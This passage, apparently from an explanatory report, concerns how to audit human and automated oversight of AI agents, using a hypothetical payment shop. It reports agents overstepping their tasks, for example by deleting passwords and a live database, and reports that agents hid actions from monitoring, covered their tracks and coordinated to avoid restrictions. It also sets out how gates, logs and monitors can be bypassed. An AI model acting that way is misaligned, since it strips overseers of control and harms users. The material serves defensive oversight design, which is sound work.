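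This decline is what one would expect from *habituation*, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. One reason for caution is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live payment service. Another is that Anthropic published the figures to support a product change that replaces the operator with an automated approver by default.

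Habituation may also develop over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and some of the extra approvals may have been justified because the code had improved.

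Reading more requests closely can catch more harmful ones than improving the engineer's judgement. Suppose she reads one request in four closely and catches 60% of the harmful ones among them. If she catches none of the others, and harmful requests are no more likely than harmless ones to get a close reading, she catches 15% of all harmful requests (0.25 × 0.60). Reading half the requests closely with the same judgement would raise this to 30%, while training that made her judgement perfect would raise it only to 25%.

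Real operators are selective about which requests they check closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This helps against a mistaken agent whose harmful request looks unusual, but less against an agent that is being steered or has its own aim, because that agent might make a harmful request look routine.

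The best way to rely less on the operator's attention is to ask for fewer approvals. The shop can let the agent read records freely, forbid it to touch the customer database, and try new settings on a few customers first, reversing them automatically if payments fail. The operator then has to approve only the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may think harder about a whole plan, but they may also reject plans that they see no danger in because they want something else.

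### Comprehension

An operator can read every word of a request and still misunderstand what will happen if she approves it. Auditors can test her understanding by inventing some changes, asking her to predict their effects, and comparing her predictions with what the changes actually do.

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases, although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

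Confidence is therefore poor evidence of comprehension, and asking "Are you sure?" at the gate is unlikely to help much. Time was more informative, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Programming skill helped too, though the groups were small: the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an operator who has used them for years may still need training in the work she is approving.

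During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw why expertise matters. The researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, its answer fell within the permitted range, so anyone checking only the answer would have accepted it. The team found the error by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer, and they needed to know how biologists do this analysis to recognise it.

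Giving operators more information doesn't always help them oversee agents. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, to answer a simple geography question. A payment engineer with a queue of requests won't read that much for each one.

The second entry in the shop's register calls for a better screen, one that shows the exact change and its likely effect, with the agent's explanation set apart and labelled as the agent's. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This may just mean that careful people look at diffs, but a diff at least gives them something concrete to check.

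The shop can prevent some mistakes without relying on the engineer to recognise a dangerous value on a screen. If a time limit above 30 seconds is never safe, the payment service can reject any such limit.

### Good faith

The question of what is the worst thing one operator could do alone, and who would find out, is easy to skip because asking it can sound like an accusation. Some vendors avoid it by defining the operator as trusted. Auditors can refute that assumption without suspecting anyone, by showing that one account can request a change, approve it and then erase the record.

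The most direct way around the approval gate is for operators to approve their own requests. To prevent this, the gate compares the requester's identity with the approver's and rejects a match. It also has to treat an agent's request as coming from the person who instructed the agent. Otherwise an engineer could tell an agent to request a change and then approve the change themselves.

For the most serious actions, the shop can require a second approver, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. If two engineers each had the 15% catch rate from the hypothetical above and missed requests independently, at least one would catch a harmful request about 28% of the time (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). That is a modest gain for twice the work, and it could disappear if each assumes the other has checked properly. The second engineer should therefore see the original change, not just the agent's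 summary, and answer before seeing her colleague's decision.

Emergencies sometimes justify letting an operator override a control. The software should record who overrode the control and why in a log that the operator can't edit, alert someone else at once, and end the override automatically. Someone also has to read the log, but in Wu and colleagues' survey only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

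### Availability

To learn what the software does when nobody is available to answer a request, auditors can leave one unanswered. They found the unsafe timeout in the shop's register this way. They should also run the test with the engineer's network connection down and with her queue full.

Slow answers are common enough that designers should plan for them. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. If the shop's gate allowed unanswered requests after an hour, delays like these would let most requests through before anyone reviewed them.

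A timeout should fail closed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of this in Claude Code's automated approver. After the approver blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If it has no way to ask anyone, it ends the run.

If the software fails closed, a payment fault at 3 a.m. may go unrepaired until morning. The shop can reduce this risk by naming a deputy to receive unanswered requests. Without a deputy, staff who are tired of blocked work may give the agent standing permission, and then nobody will receive its requests.

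### Configuration

The engineer also writes the permission rules, and the software follows them even when they permit more than she intended. To check for this, the auditors take a list of actions that the shop's policy forbids, submit each one on a test copy and record which ones the rules allow.

Overly broad rules are common. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Each rule probably saved someone from a tedious prompt, but together the rules can leave operators supervising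 much less than they think.

Oversight software could let people set rules calmly in advance so that they decide less in the moment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. In a third group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participant.

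Participants who set standing rules blocked about 40% of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action. The difference remained statistically reliable after adjustment. The participants with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them anyway. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

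The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, so fewer prompts did not by themselves make people more careful. Choosing "ask" may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish that. It was a short simulation with nothing real at stake, and Yan filled up the standing-rules group with later recruits who had not been randomly assigned.

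With safe defaults, less depends on the engineer's rules. A new agent starts with permission to read only what its task requires, and every extra permission expires unless someone renews it. Before saving a broad rule, the software can show the engineer which of last month's blocked requests the rule would have allowed. It can also refuse to apply the most dangerous rules. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores permission rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary programs, but those rules take effect again when the user leaves that mode.

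### Automation bias and the two-person rule in EU law

The EU's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Passi and Singh make similar recommendations.

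Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

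These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that adjusts a shop's payment settings would probably fall outside Article 14.

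Auditors should treat the two duties differently. The two-person rule is easy to test, because they can check whether the system blocks action after one confirmation and whether the second person works independently. Awareness of automation bias is harder to demonstrate and may not change behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that a warning on the payment screen would be a weak control, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, and knowing about incidents differs from knowing about automation bias.

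### The case for trusting operators

Someone must hold final authority, so the software can't take every decision away from operators. A second approver may also be careless, and so may a third. Rules can't cover every emergency, so somebody has to be able to change them. Whoever has that power is an operator the software must trust to some extent.

Operators also catch some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people and agents respond to manipulative web pages, such as those with terms hidden further down. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent, largely because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected. However, their attention narrowed to the agent's path, and they missed some of its actions. In Yan's study, the participants who decided on every action blocked more than half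 of the unrequested ones, even though they had no software background. Anthropic makes automated approval its default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Experienced operators may also supervise in ways that approval figures don't measure. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users of Claude Code automatically approved more actions but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who rarely refuses a request may still be watching the work and ready to step in.

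An auditor who finds that the software trusts the engineer shouldn't automatically recommend another check. The software should protect against her most likely and most harmful failures without preventing her from acting. Extra checks do the most damage when she needs to stop the agent quickly.

### Why stopping should need fewer approvals than permitting

A mistaken approval usually does much more harm than a mistaken stop. If the engineer stops a harmless run, the shop loses some work and can start again, but if she permits a harmful change, customers may lose money before anyone can reverse it. It should therefore be easy to stop a run and hard to get permission for a change.

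A two-person rule for permitting an action lets either person prevent it, but the same rule for stopping an agent means the agent keeps running if either person refuses or is asleep. Suppose each of two engineers has an 80% chance of responding within a minute, independently of the other. The chance of stopping the agent within that minute is 96% if either can do it alone, but 64% if both must agree.

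What matters is the effect of the action, whatever its button says. Turning off the monitor stops something, but it gives the agent more freedom, so it should need the same approval as any other new permission. The shop might set these rules:

| Action | Who can do it | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Any engineer on duty | The log records it and a colleague gets an alert |
| Withdraw a standing approval | Any engineer on duty | Takes effect at once, including for requests already in the queue |
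| Approve a payment change | Two engineers, neither of whom requested it | Each proves her identity again |
| Restart the agent after a stop | Two engineers | They read the reason for the stop first |
| Turn off the monitor or widen the agent's permissions | Two engineers | The change expires automatically |

If stops are easy, a malicious engineer could halt the payment agent again and again. The log and the alert make this visible, and her manager can remove her access. A stop can also do harm if it interrupts a change halfway, as the STPA analysis of the shop showed. The payment service should therefore respond to a stop by finishing the change or restoring the previous setting. Requiring a second approval before a stop would not solve that problem and would give the agent more time to act.

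## Where the software trusts the agent too much

The shop's payment agent writes its own summaries, works under an account with more access than any single job requires, and reads complaints from strangers. The oversight software has to leave some decisions to the agent, such as which records to read first. But the software shouldn't rely on the agent for any fact or limit that the gate, the monitor or the payment service could establish without it. An agent can break a trust assumption without bad intentions, and much of the evidence comes from agents doing harmless work.

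### The agent's description of its action

The auditor asks where the software got each word on the approval screen. In the second entry in the shop's register, one source is unreliable, because the screen shows only the agent's own summary of any longer change. To refute the assumption that the summary is true, the auditor can submit two requests with the same summary but different effects. If the two screens look identical, the engineer can't know which effect they are approving.

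*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) expresses the flaw in symbols. Let θ(a) be the true details of an action *a*, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Current prompts build the description σ from a label ℓ on a web page and text *m* from the model, so σ = f(ℓ, m), which leaves out θ(a). The paper proposes σ = g(θ(a), I) instead, where I is the user's own instruction.

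In one design for agents that operate a web browser, trusted code reads a form's real destination, recipient and amount before the agent submits the form. The code shows these details on a card in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't restyle or cover them. The card flags a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned, and its most prominent button is "Deny".

To test the card, Irshad and colleagues built 24 tasks on local web pages, 13 of which contained an attack, and ran them with five models. The harmful action went through in 78% of attack trials with no gate, 72% with a confirmation prompt that took its wording from the page's labels, and 0% with the card. Agents using the card still finished 78% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 80% with no gate. The design needs no extra model calls, so the main burden is on the user, who must answer slightly under one confirmation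 per ordinary task.

The zero is weaker evidence because a fixed rule stood in for the user and refused every action the card marked as risky. The design caught the harmful actions in these tasks, but a tired engineer might not press "Deny" as reliably. Three of the five models also ran only some of the tasks.

A coding agent's actions are harder to describe than a browser agent's. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) borrows the same idea from hardware wallets, small devices that show each payment on their own screen before they sign it. A payment is easy to read, but a command that an agent types may start a script that downloads another program, and no software can explain every such command. Weng's rule is that the software must label anything it can't explain as "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe.

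Weng's prototype keeps a list of trusted tools and lets their inspectable uses pass without a prompt. On a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse common programs, it flagged 90.0% and let the other 10.0% through without a prompt, all via trusted tools. On 28,798 ordinary commands from another catalogue, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce needless prompts but let more misuse through. The prototype isn't ready for engineers to use, because an engineer who saw "uninspectable" on nearly nine commands in ten would soon approve them by habit.

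An earlier version of the prototype let no misuse through on test cases that Weng wrote, but in other cases it let through common kinds of misuse. Designers' own test cases are therefore weak evidence, and auditors should bring others.

### Approval binding, step by step

An accurate description of a request is of little use to the engineer approving it if a different request then runs. The auditor identifies what could change between the engineer's click and the request reaching the payment service, then makes that change on a test copy. If the altered request still runs, the software has allowed a request the engineer didn't approve.

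Trusting the agent too much can cause failures even with no attacker present. In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks in projects built to expose these failures, with 19 or 20 runs for each kind. In at least 94% of the relevant runs, an approval for one session or agent also let a different one act. In another set-up, a script already in the project made an approved command do something extra in 45% of runs. Because the projects were designed to expose the failures, these rates don't predict how often they happen elsewhere. Wang also decided what each approval should cover, and a product's maker might reasonably want some approvals to outlast a session.

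Approval binding prevents most substitutions of this kind. It relies on a *digest*, a short string that a program computes from some data. The same data always gives the same digest, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same one. For the payment change, binding works like this:

1. The software takes the exact request that the payment service would receive and writes it in a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter.
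2. It derives the description on the engineer's screen from that request, not from the agent's explanation.
3. It computes a digest of the action, its target and the context: d = H(action, target, context), where H is the digest function.
4. The engineer approves, and her device signs *d* with a key that the agent can't reach. The signature is necessary because the agent could compute a digest too.
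5. Just before execution, the component that will make the change computes a new digest, d′, from what it is about to run and the current context. It goes ahead only if d′ = d, the signature is valid, and the approval is neither out of date nor already used.

Designers most often leave out the context of an approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for an approval of a call whose effect has since changed. For example, an engineer might approve a message to a mailing list, and a hundred people might join the list before the message is sent. The call is still the same, but the message now goes to those people too.

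| What the digest covers | In the payment example | What a mismatch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Raise the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds | The value changed after approval |
| Target | The live service's configuration file | The change would go to another file or service |
| State at approval | A digest of the file as the engineer saw it | Someone has edited the file since |
| Agent and session | The payment agent, in this run | Another agent is using the approval |

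Slides from UT Austin give the everyday example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The approval names the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times, and includes a digest of the questions. It also requires that the quiz still be unpublished and unattempted.

The designs differ in how they carry out the last step. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a gateway beyond the agent's reach stores the call, the approver's phone signs its digest, and the gateway runs only the stored copy, so the agent can't swap in a different call. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), each approval is valid for one use, and the component that runs the action also records the use, so a later crash elsewhere in the software doesn't make the approval usable again.

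The digest should cover only the facts that would have changed the engineer's decision. If it covered every file on the payment server, any unrelated edit would cancel her approval, and she would get used to approving the same thing twice.

### What binding costs and what it misses

Computing and checking digests takes very little time. Weng's prototype analysed a command in 0.056 milliseconds on average, and it refused all three swaps that Weng tried after approval. However, that time doesn't include the two most demanding parts of the design, which Weng assumed rather than built: a display that the agent can't touch and a guarantee that every action passes through the software.

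Binding an approval to a command ensures that the approved command is the one that runs, but that command may do more than its text suggests. Wang built an approval token that covers seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, its inputs, the permitted scope and an expiry time. When Wang replayed 118 recorded runs with the token, it stopped every run in which an approval had passed to a different agent or session. Among the runs in which an approved command set off other scripts in the project, the token changed the outcome of only one, because every field still matched.

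Catching such effects requires looking at what the command does. Wang suggests examining a project's scripts before granting an approval, but hasn't tested this. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the software runs the command provisionally, reports the effects it observed to an automated approver, and keeps the result only if the approver allows it. The approver is told not to treat a lack of visible effects as proof of safety, because a command can set something up to run later.

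No one can bind an approval to a change that doesn't exist yet. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) contrasts two jobs for a coding agent. If the operator has already reviewed an exact correction and only wants the agent to apply it, she can register its digest beforehand. If the agent still has to find the fault and write the correction, she has no digest to register yet. An engineer who tells the agent to "fix the timeouts" has approved an attempt, but she still needs to approve the resulting change.

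For the most serious actions, the shop can combine binding with the second approver described earlier. In *threshold signing*, an action runs only if at least *k* of *n* registered people sign it, such as two of five engineers. Wang cites Zheng and Zhang's *From Review to Authorization* (2026), which proposes *key-isolated* threshold signing, where the keys are kept in processes separate from the agent's. The isolation matters as much as the number of signatures, because an agent that controls a laptop with two keys on it can sign with both.

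In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies threshold approval to robots, checking *r* separate signatures should take about *r* times as long as checking one, but the wait for supervisors to respond may be the larger delay. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) counts each person only once towards the threshold, but notes that a malicious person with a valid key can still sign a harmful decision. The signature only ensures that the person can't later deny the decision and that the system didn't invent it.

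### Staying within the task

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to tidy up the payment service's old log settings, and the agent also deletes a configuration file that looked unused. The description was accurate and the right command ran, but nobody had asked for the deletion. To look for such unrequested changes, auditors give the agent harmless jobs on a test copy of the system, compare the copy before and after, and list every change the job didn't call for.

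In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents overstep when given harmless tasks, using 500 tasks, four agents, six models and about 7,500 runs. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something outside the task or read sensitive files that it had no reason to open. In one task, the user asked the agent to clean up a folder that held rubbish, project notes and the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

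Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are permissive by default, and between 5.4% and 27.7% of their runs were overeager, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which asks before it continues, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which suggests that the shop can reduce overeager behaviour a good deal through the software around the model. OpenHands completed about three-quarters of its tasks, slightly more than the others, so its low rate didn't come from doing less.

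These rates are probably somewhat high. A person re-checked 50 runs and found that the automatic scoring had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all from one type of task. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it used tasks designed to bring out that behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

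Qu and colleagues also found that a test can easily hide the problem. In each of 76 pairs of tasks, one version included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch and the other didn't. With one model in Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%, and with two others from 3.9% to 15.8% and 21.1%. In the larger set of tasks, where other features also varied, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Auditors should therefore word their test requests as the shop's engineers do, who probably write in a hurry and don't list limits.

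Stating the limits takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is more effective if the software also enforces them by giving the agent temporary permissions based on the task. An agent assigned to change log settings gets write access to those settings, and the gate holds anything else. Deleted files can go to a holding area for a week.

Checking permissions one action at a time still misses harm that results from several actions together. The agent may be allowed to read the customer list and to send email, although the shop would never let it email the list to anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the engineer approving an action what workflow it would complete. The engineer then sees "sends 4,000 customer records outside the company" instead of "sends an email".

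### Inherited credentials

An agent often runs under the account of whoever started it and can use whatever that person can use. NVIDIA's red team found other people taking advantage of this. The auditors now ask what the agent itself could do with every credential it can reach, including passwords stored in files and the user's signed-in website sessions. For each one, they try a harmless action that the task doesn't need, such as having the payment agent open the refunds page. If the action succeeds, the agent has inherited more access than it should have.

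Giving an agent access it doesn't need can make its errors disastrous. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the live database of a company, PocketOS, and a backup on the same volume. Whatever the cause, one agent shouldn't have had the access to delete both.

The direct fix is to give the agent its own account, with a credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends. For the most sensitive actions, the agent needn't hold a credential. In *Hardware Keystores*, a separate device keeps the signing key and returns a signature, so the agent can request signatures but never reads the key. It could still request a signature for something that shouldn't be signed, so the design also limits how many signatures it can request.

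Credentials with narrow permissions make more work for the team, because someone has to decide what each task needs. If they allow too little, the agent gets stuck partway through, and engineers will want to let it use their own accounts again. The software should therefore make it quick to request one extra permission for one task.

### Text from outside and messages from other agents

The Comet audit showed that text on a web page can redirect an agent. To test the payment agent, the auditors plant a harmless instruction in a fake complaint and watch for a harmless action that only that instruction could explain. One such action disproves the assumption that complaints can't redirect the agent. If the agent doesn't take the action, the assumption may still be false, because a different wording might have worked.

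For this reason, the remedy shouldn't depend on the model recognising bad instructions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that nothing the agent reads should have authority. Before an action takes effect, the program around the model checks that someone with authority approved the action, its important details and its effects. At the shop, the agent could look up an order number given in a complaint, but the complaint couldn't determine which account receives a refund.

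Some influence gets past even this. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes text that gives an agent orders from text that skews its judgement, using the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. Likewise, a false complaint might convince the payment agent that the bank is slow, leading it to request a permitted change for a bad reason. The gate can't detect that, so the engineer needs to see the agent's evidence as well as the change it requests.

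Messages from other agents look more trustworthy than a stranger's complaint, and models may give them too much weight. In one experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a Llama model acted on unsigned claims in 98.3% of cases. In another, it acted in 54.2% of cases where the proof of approval was invalid. A signature helps only if the program that carries out the action, rather than the model, checks it.

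Signed messages can also be wrong. Suppose the engineer tells a coordinating agent to raise the time limit once Friday's sale is over. The coordinator summarises the job for a second agent but leaves out the instruction to wait until after the sale. Its message is genuine and nobody has altered it, but the second agent makes the change during the sale. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) treats this kind of omission as a separate threat from tampering, because signing can't correct an error made before the message was signed.

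The shop should therefore pass the engineer's original conditions along with the task and have a simple program check that they are met before the change takes effect. *Signed but Not Safe* also counts how often the correct action goes ahead, so that a system can't look safe by doing nothing. Auditors would benefit from doing the same, because a gate that rejects every message from another agent would pass a test that measures only safety, but the shop's staff would switch it off within a week.

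### Rules, monitors and logs

The auditors sign in as the agent on a test copy of the software and try to edit the permission rules, change the monitor's settings and delete a log entry. If any of these attempts succeeds, the assumption that the agent can't alter the controls over it is false. The auditors should also fill the disk, because an agent that is only trying to free space might delete last month's logs.

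Engineers often treat monitoring and logging as tools for finding faults, so they let the service carry on when a few records are lost. That is sensible when the worst outcome is a slow web page, but in oversight software it makes the monitor fail open, meaning the agent can keep acting unmonitored. The monitor can flag only what reaches it, and an agent whose records have stopped arriving looks much like an idle one. The monitor's code and settings therefore need as much protection as the gate's.

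AI companies face this problem with their own agents. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, reported weaknesses that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The finding isn't evidence that any agent did so. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR hasn't checked the fixes, and it estimated that 6% to 25% of traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents wasn't eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

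The shop should run the monitor and the log on a separate machine, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent's machine may add log entries but not change or remove them. If the entries are numbered in sequence, a gap shows that something is missing. If entries stop arriving while the agent is working, the gate should block further changes. Two engineers must approve any change to the rules or the monitor, whether the agent or a person requests it.

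A log can be protected from alteration and still contain false entries. Some systems link entries by their digests, so that anyone can detect a later edit. *Right to History* (2026) describes one in which the agent carries out an action elsewhere and then reports the result. The software checks the report's format but not its accuracy, so a mistaken report becomes a permanent entry in the log. At the shop, the payment service should write its own record of each change, and someone should compare it with the agent's.

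An approval log should include the evidence that the approver saw, as well as their name and decision. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log may keep the decision but lose this evidence. Without it, nobody can tell later whether the approver missed a warning or never received one. Pollishetty and Cargill concluded from the interfaces of ten programs for running agents that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

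Such records matter most after something has gone wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and METR then called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers will need records that the agents under investigation could not have changed.

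### Routes that avoid the gate

All these protections work only if the action reaches the software that applies them. The auditors compare the changes in the payment service with the approvals at the gate, and any change without an approval shows that there is a route around the gate. This comparison finds only routes that somebody has used, so the auditors also try the other routes on the map, such as the administrator's console and the program that restores backups.

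Qu and colleagues found that typed commands weren't a complete record of what coding agents did, because the agents also have built-in tools that read and edit files without issuing a command. They had to add a second source of records. Wang tried to repeat the approval tests on Codex CLI and found no approval step for individual actions in the one mode that a script could run, but couldn't rule out a configuration mistake.

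*Guarded Commits* has the simplest remedy, which is to give the credential for the final action only to the gate, the component that checks approvals. If the payment service accepts changes only from the gate, a request that bypasses the gate fails. The shop no longer has to find and guard every possible route to the payment service, but it must protect the gate's credential very carefully and have a tested procedure for emergencies in which the gate is broken.

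### Mistaken agents and agents that work against their overseers

The same assumption can fail through an ordinary error or through an effort to escape control:

| Assumption | A mistaken agent | An agent that works against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The description is true | Misreads the records and explains the change wrongly | Chooses the explanation most likely to win approval |
| The agent stays within the task | Tidies up more than anyone asked | Makes each step look like part of the task |
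| Messages between agents are reliable | Drops a condition from a summary | Coordinates with other agents to avoid controls |
| The log is complete | Deletes old entries to save space | Removes the entries about itself |
| Every action reaches the gate | Takes another route because it is quicker | Searches for a route with no gate |

Most of the remedies work against both mistaken agents and agents that deliberately evade oversight, so the shop can justify them without determining the agent's intent. Some precautions, such as keeping the signing key secret, matter almost entirely against deliberate evasion. Wang's prototype kept its key in a file that the agent's user account could read. A mistaken agent is very unlikely to misuse the key, but an agent trying to approve its own requests could use it to defeat the whole scheme.

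A mistaken agent should make much the same errors in a realistic test as it does at work, so a rate like those of Qu and colleagues is at least a rough guide. Such a rate reveals little about an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test, so auditors should also treat the agent's account as if an intruder had taken it over and enter the worst requests themselves. Weng's threat model similarly assumes an attacker who controls everything the agent produces and knows the whole design.

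Some evidence supports this caution. In May 2026, METR published 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies acted against their users' intentions, and The Decoder reports that in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. Agents at OpenAI also used an outside website to exchange ways of avoiding restrictions, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian-language summary of Reuters' reporting. If that is accurate, auditors can't assume that agents communicate only through the connections on the map, and they should check which outside sites the payment agent can write to.

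## Automated approvers: moving trust from people to software

An automated approver answers permission requests in the operator's place. The shop might want one because its engineer can't read every request carefully, and because a job that stops for her every few minutes can't run overnight. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's post launching its own approver, gives the second reason: with the default prompts, users can't start a large task and walk away. Some had responded by turning permission checks off.

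An automated approver runs continuously and isn't subject to fatigue, so the shop relies less on the engineer's attention and availability. The shop still relies on the rules she writes and on messages in her name actually coming from her, because the approver treats those messages as evidence of what she authorised. It now also assumes that a language model can tell from a limited record whether an action is dangerous and whether she asked for it.

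### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Anthropic's engineering account lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow hostile text, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the approver mainly for the first two, using cases from its incident log. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository.

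Most actions never reach the approver. The software automatically allows read-only tools and any action covered by the user's narrow permission rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review those later in the project's version history. The approver checks the rest, including most shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

For each of these actions, the approver reads the user's messages and the actions the agent has proposed, such as the exact text of a command. The software withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the approver to allow a bad action. It also withholds what the agent's tools returned, such as web pages and file contents, because hostile text usually arrives that way. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about apparent attacks. When Anthropic gave the approver everything,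 the approver did worse on a test set of overeager actions. An approver that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Sometimes the decision depends on the withheld material. Suppose the engineer writes "fix the timeouts" and the agent asks to raise the limit to 20 seconds. The approver receives her message and the new value, but not the records the agent consulted, so it can't determine whether the figure came from the bank's documentation or a stranger's complaint. Anthropic accepts this drawback because withholding the material helps the approver resist hostile text.

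The model decides in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it would block, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or bypassing review. According to Anthropic's current manual, the rule against sending sensitive data outside is the only default rule that users can't override, though customers can add more of that kind. The other default rules don't apply if the user's message specifically describes the action. For example, a user who wants a repository's history overwritten has to ask for that, because a request to clean up the repository doesn't authorise it.

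When the approver blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A person hears about it only if the agent asks or reaches the limit on blocked actions described earlier. Users can also write rules that always force a prompt for certain actions. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, although users and administrators can choose another mode.

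### Anthropic's error rates

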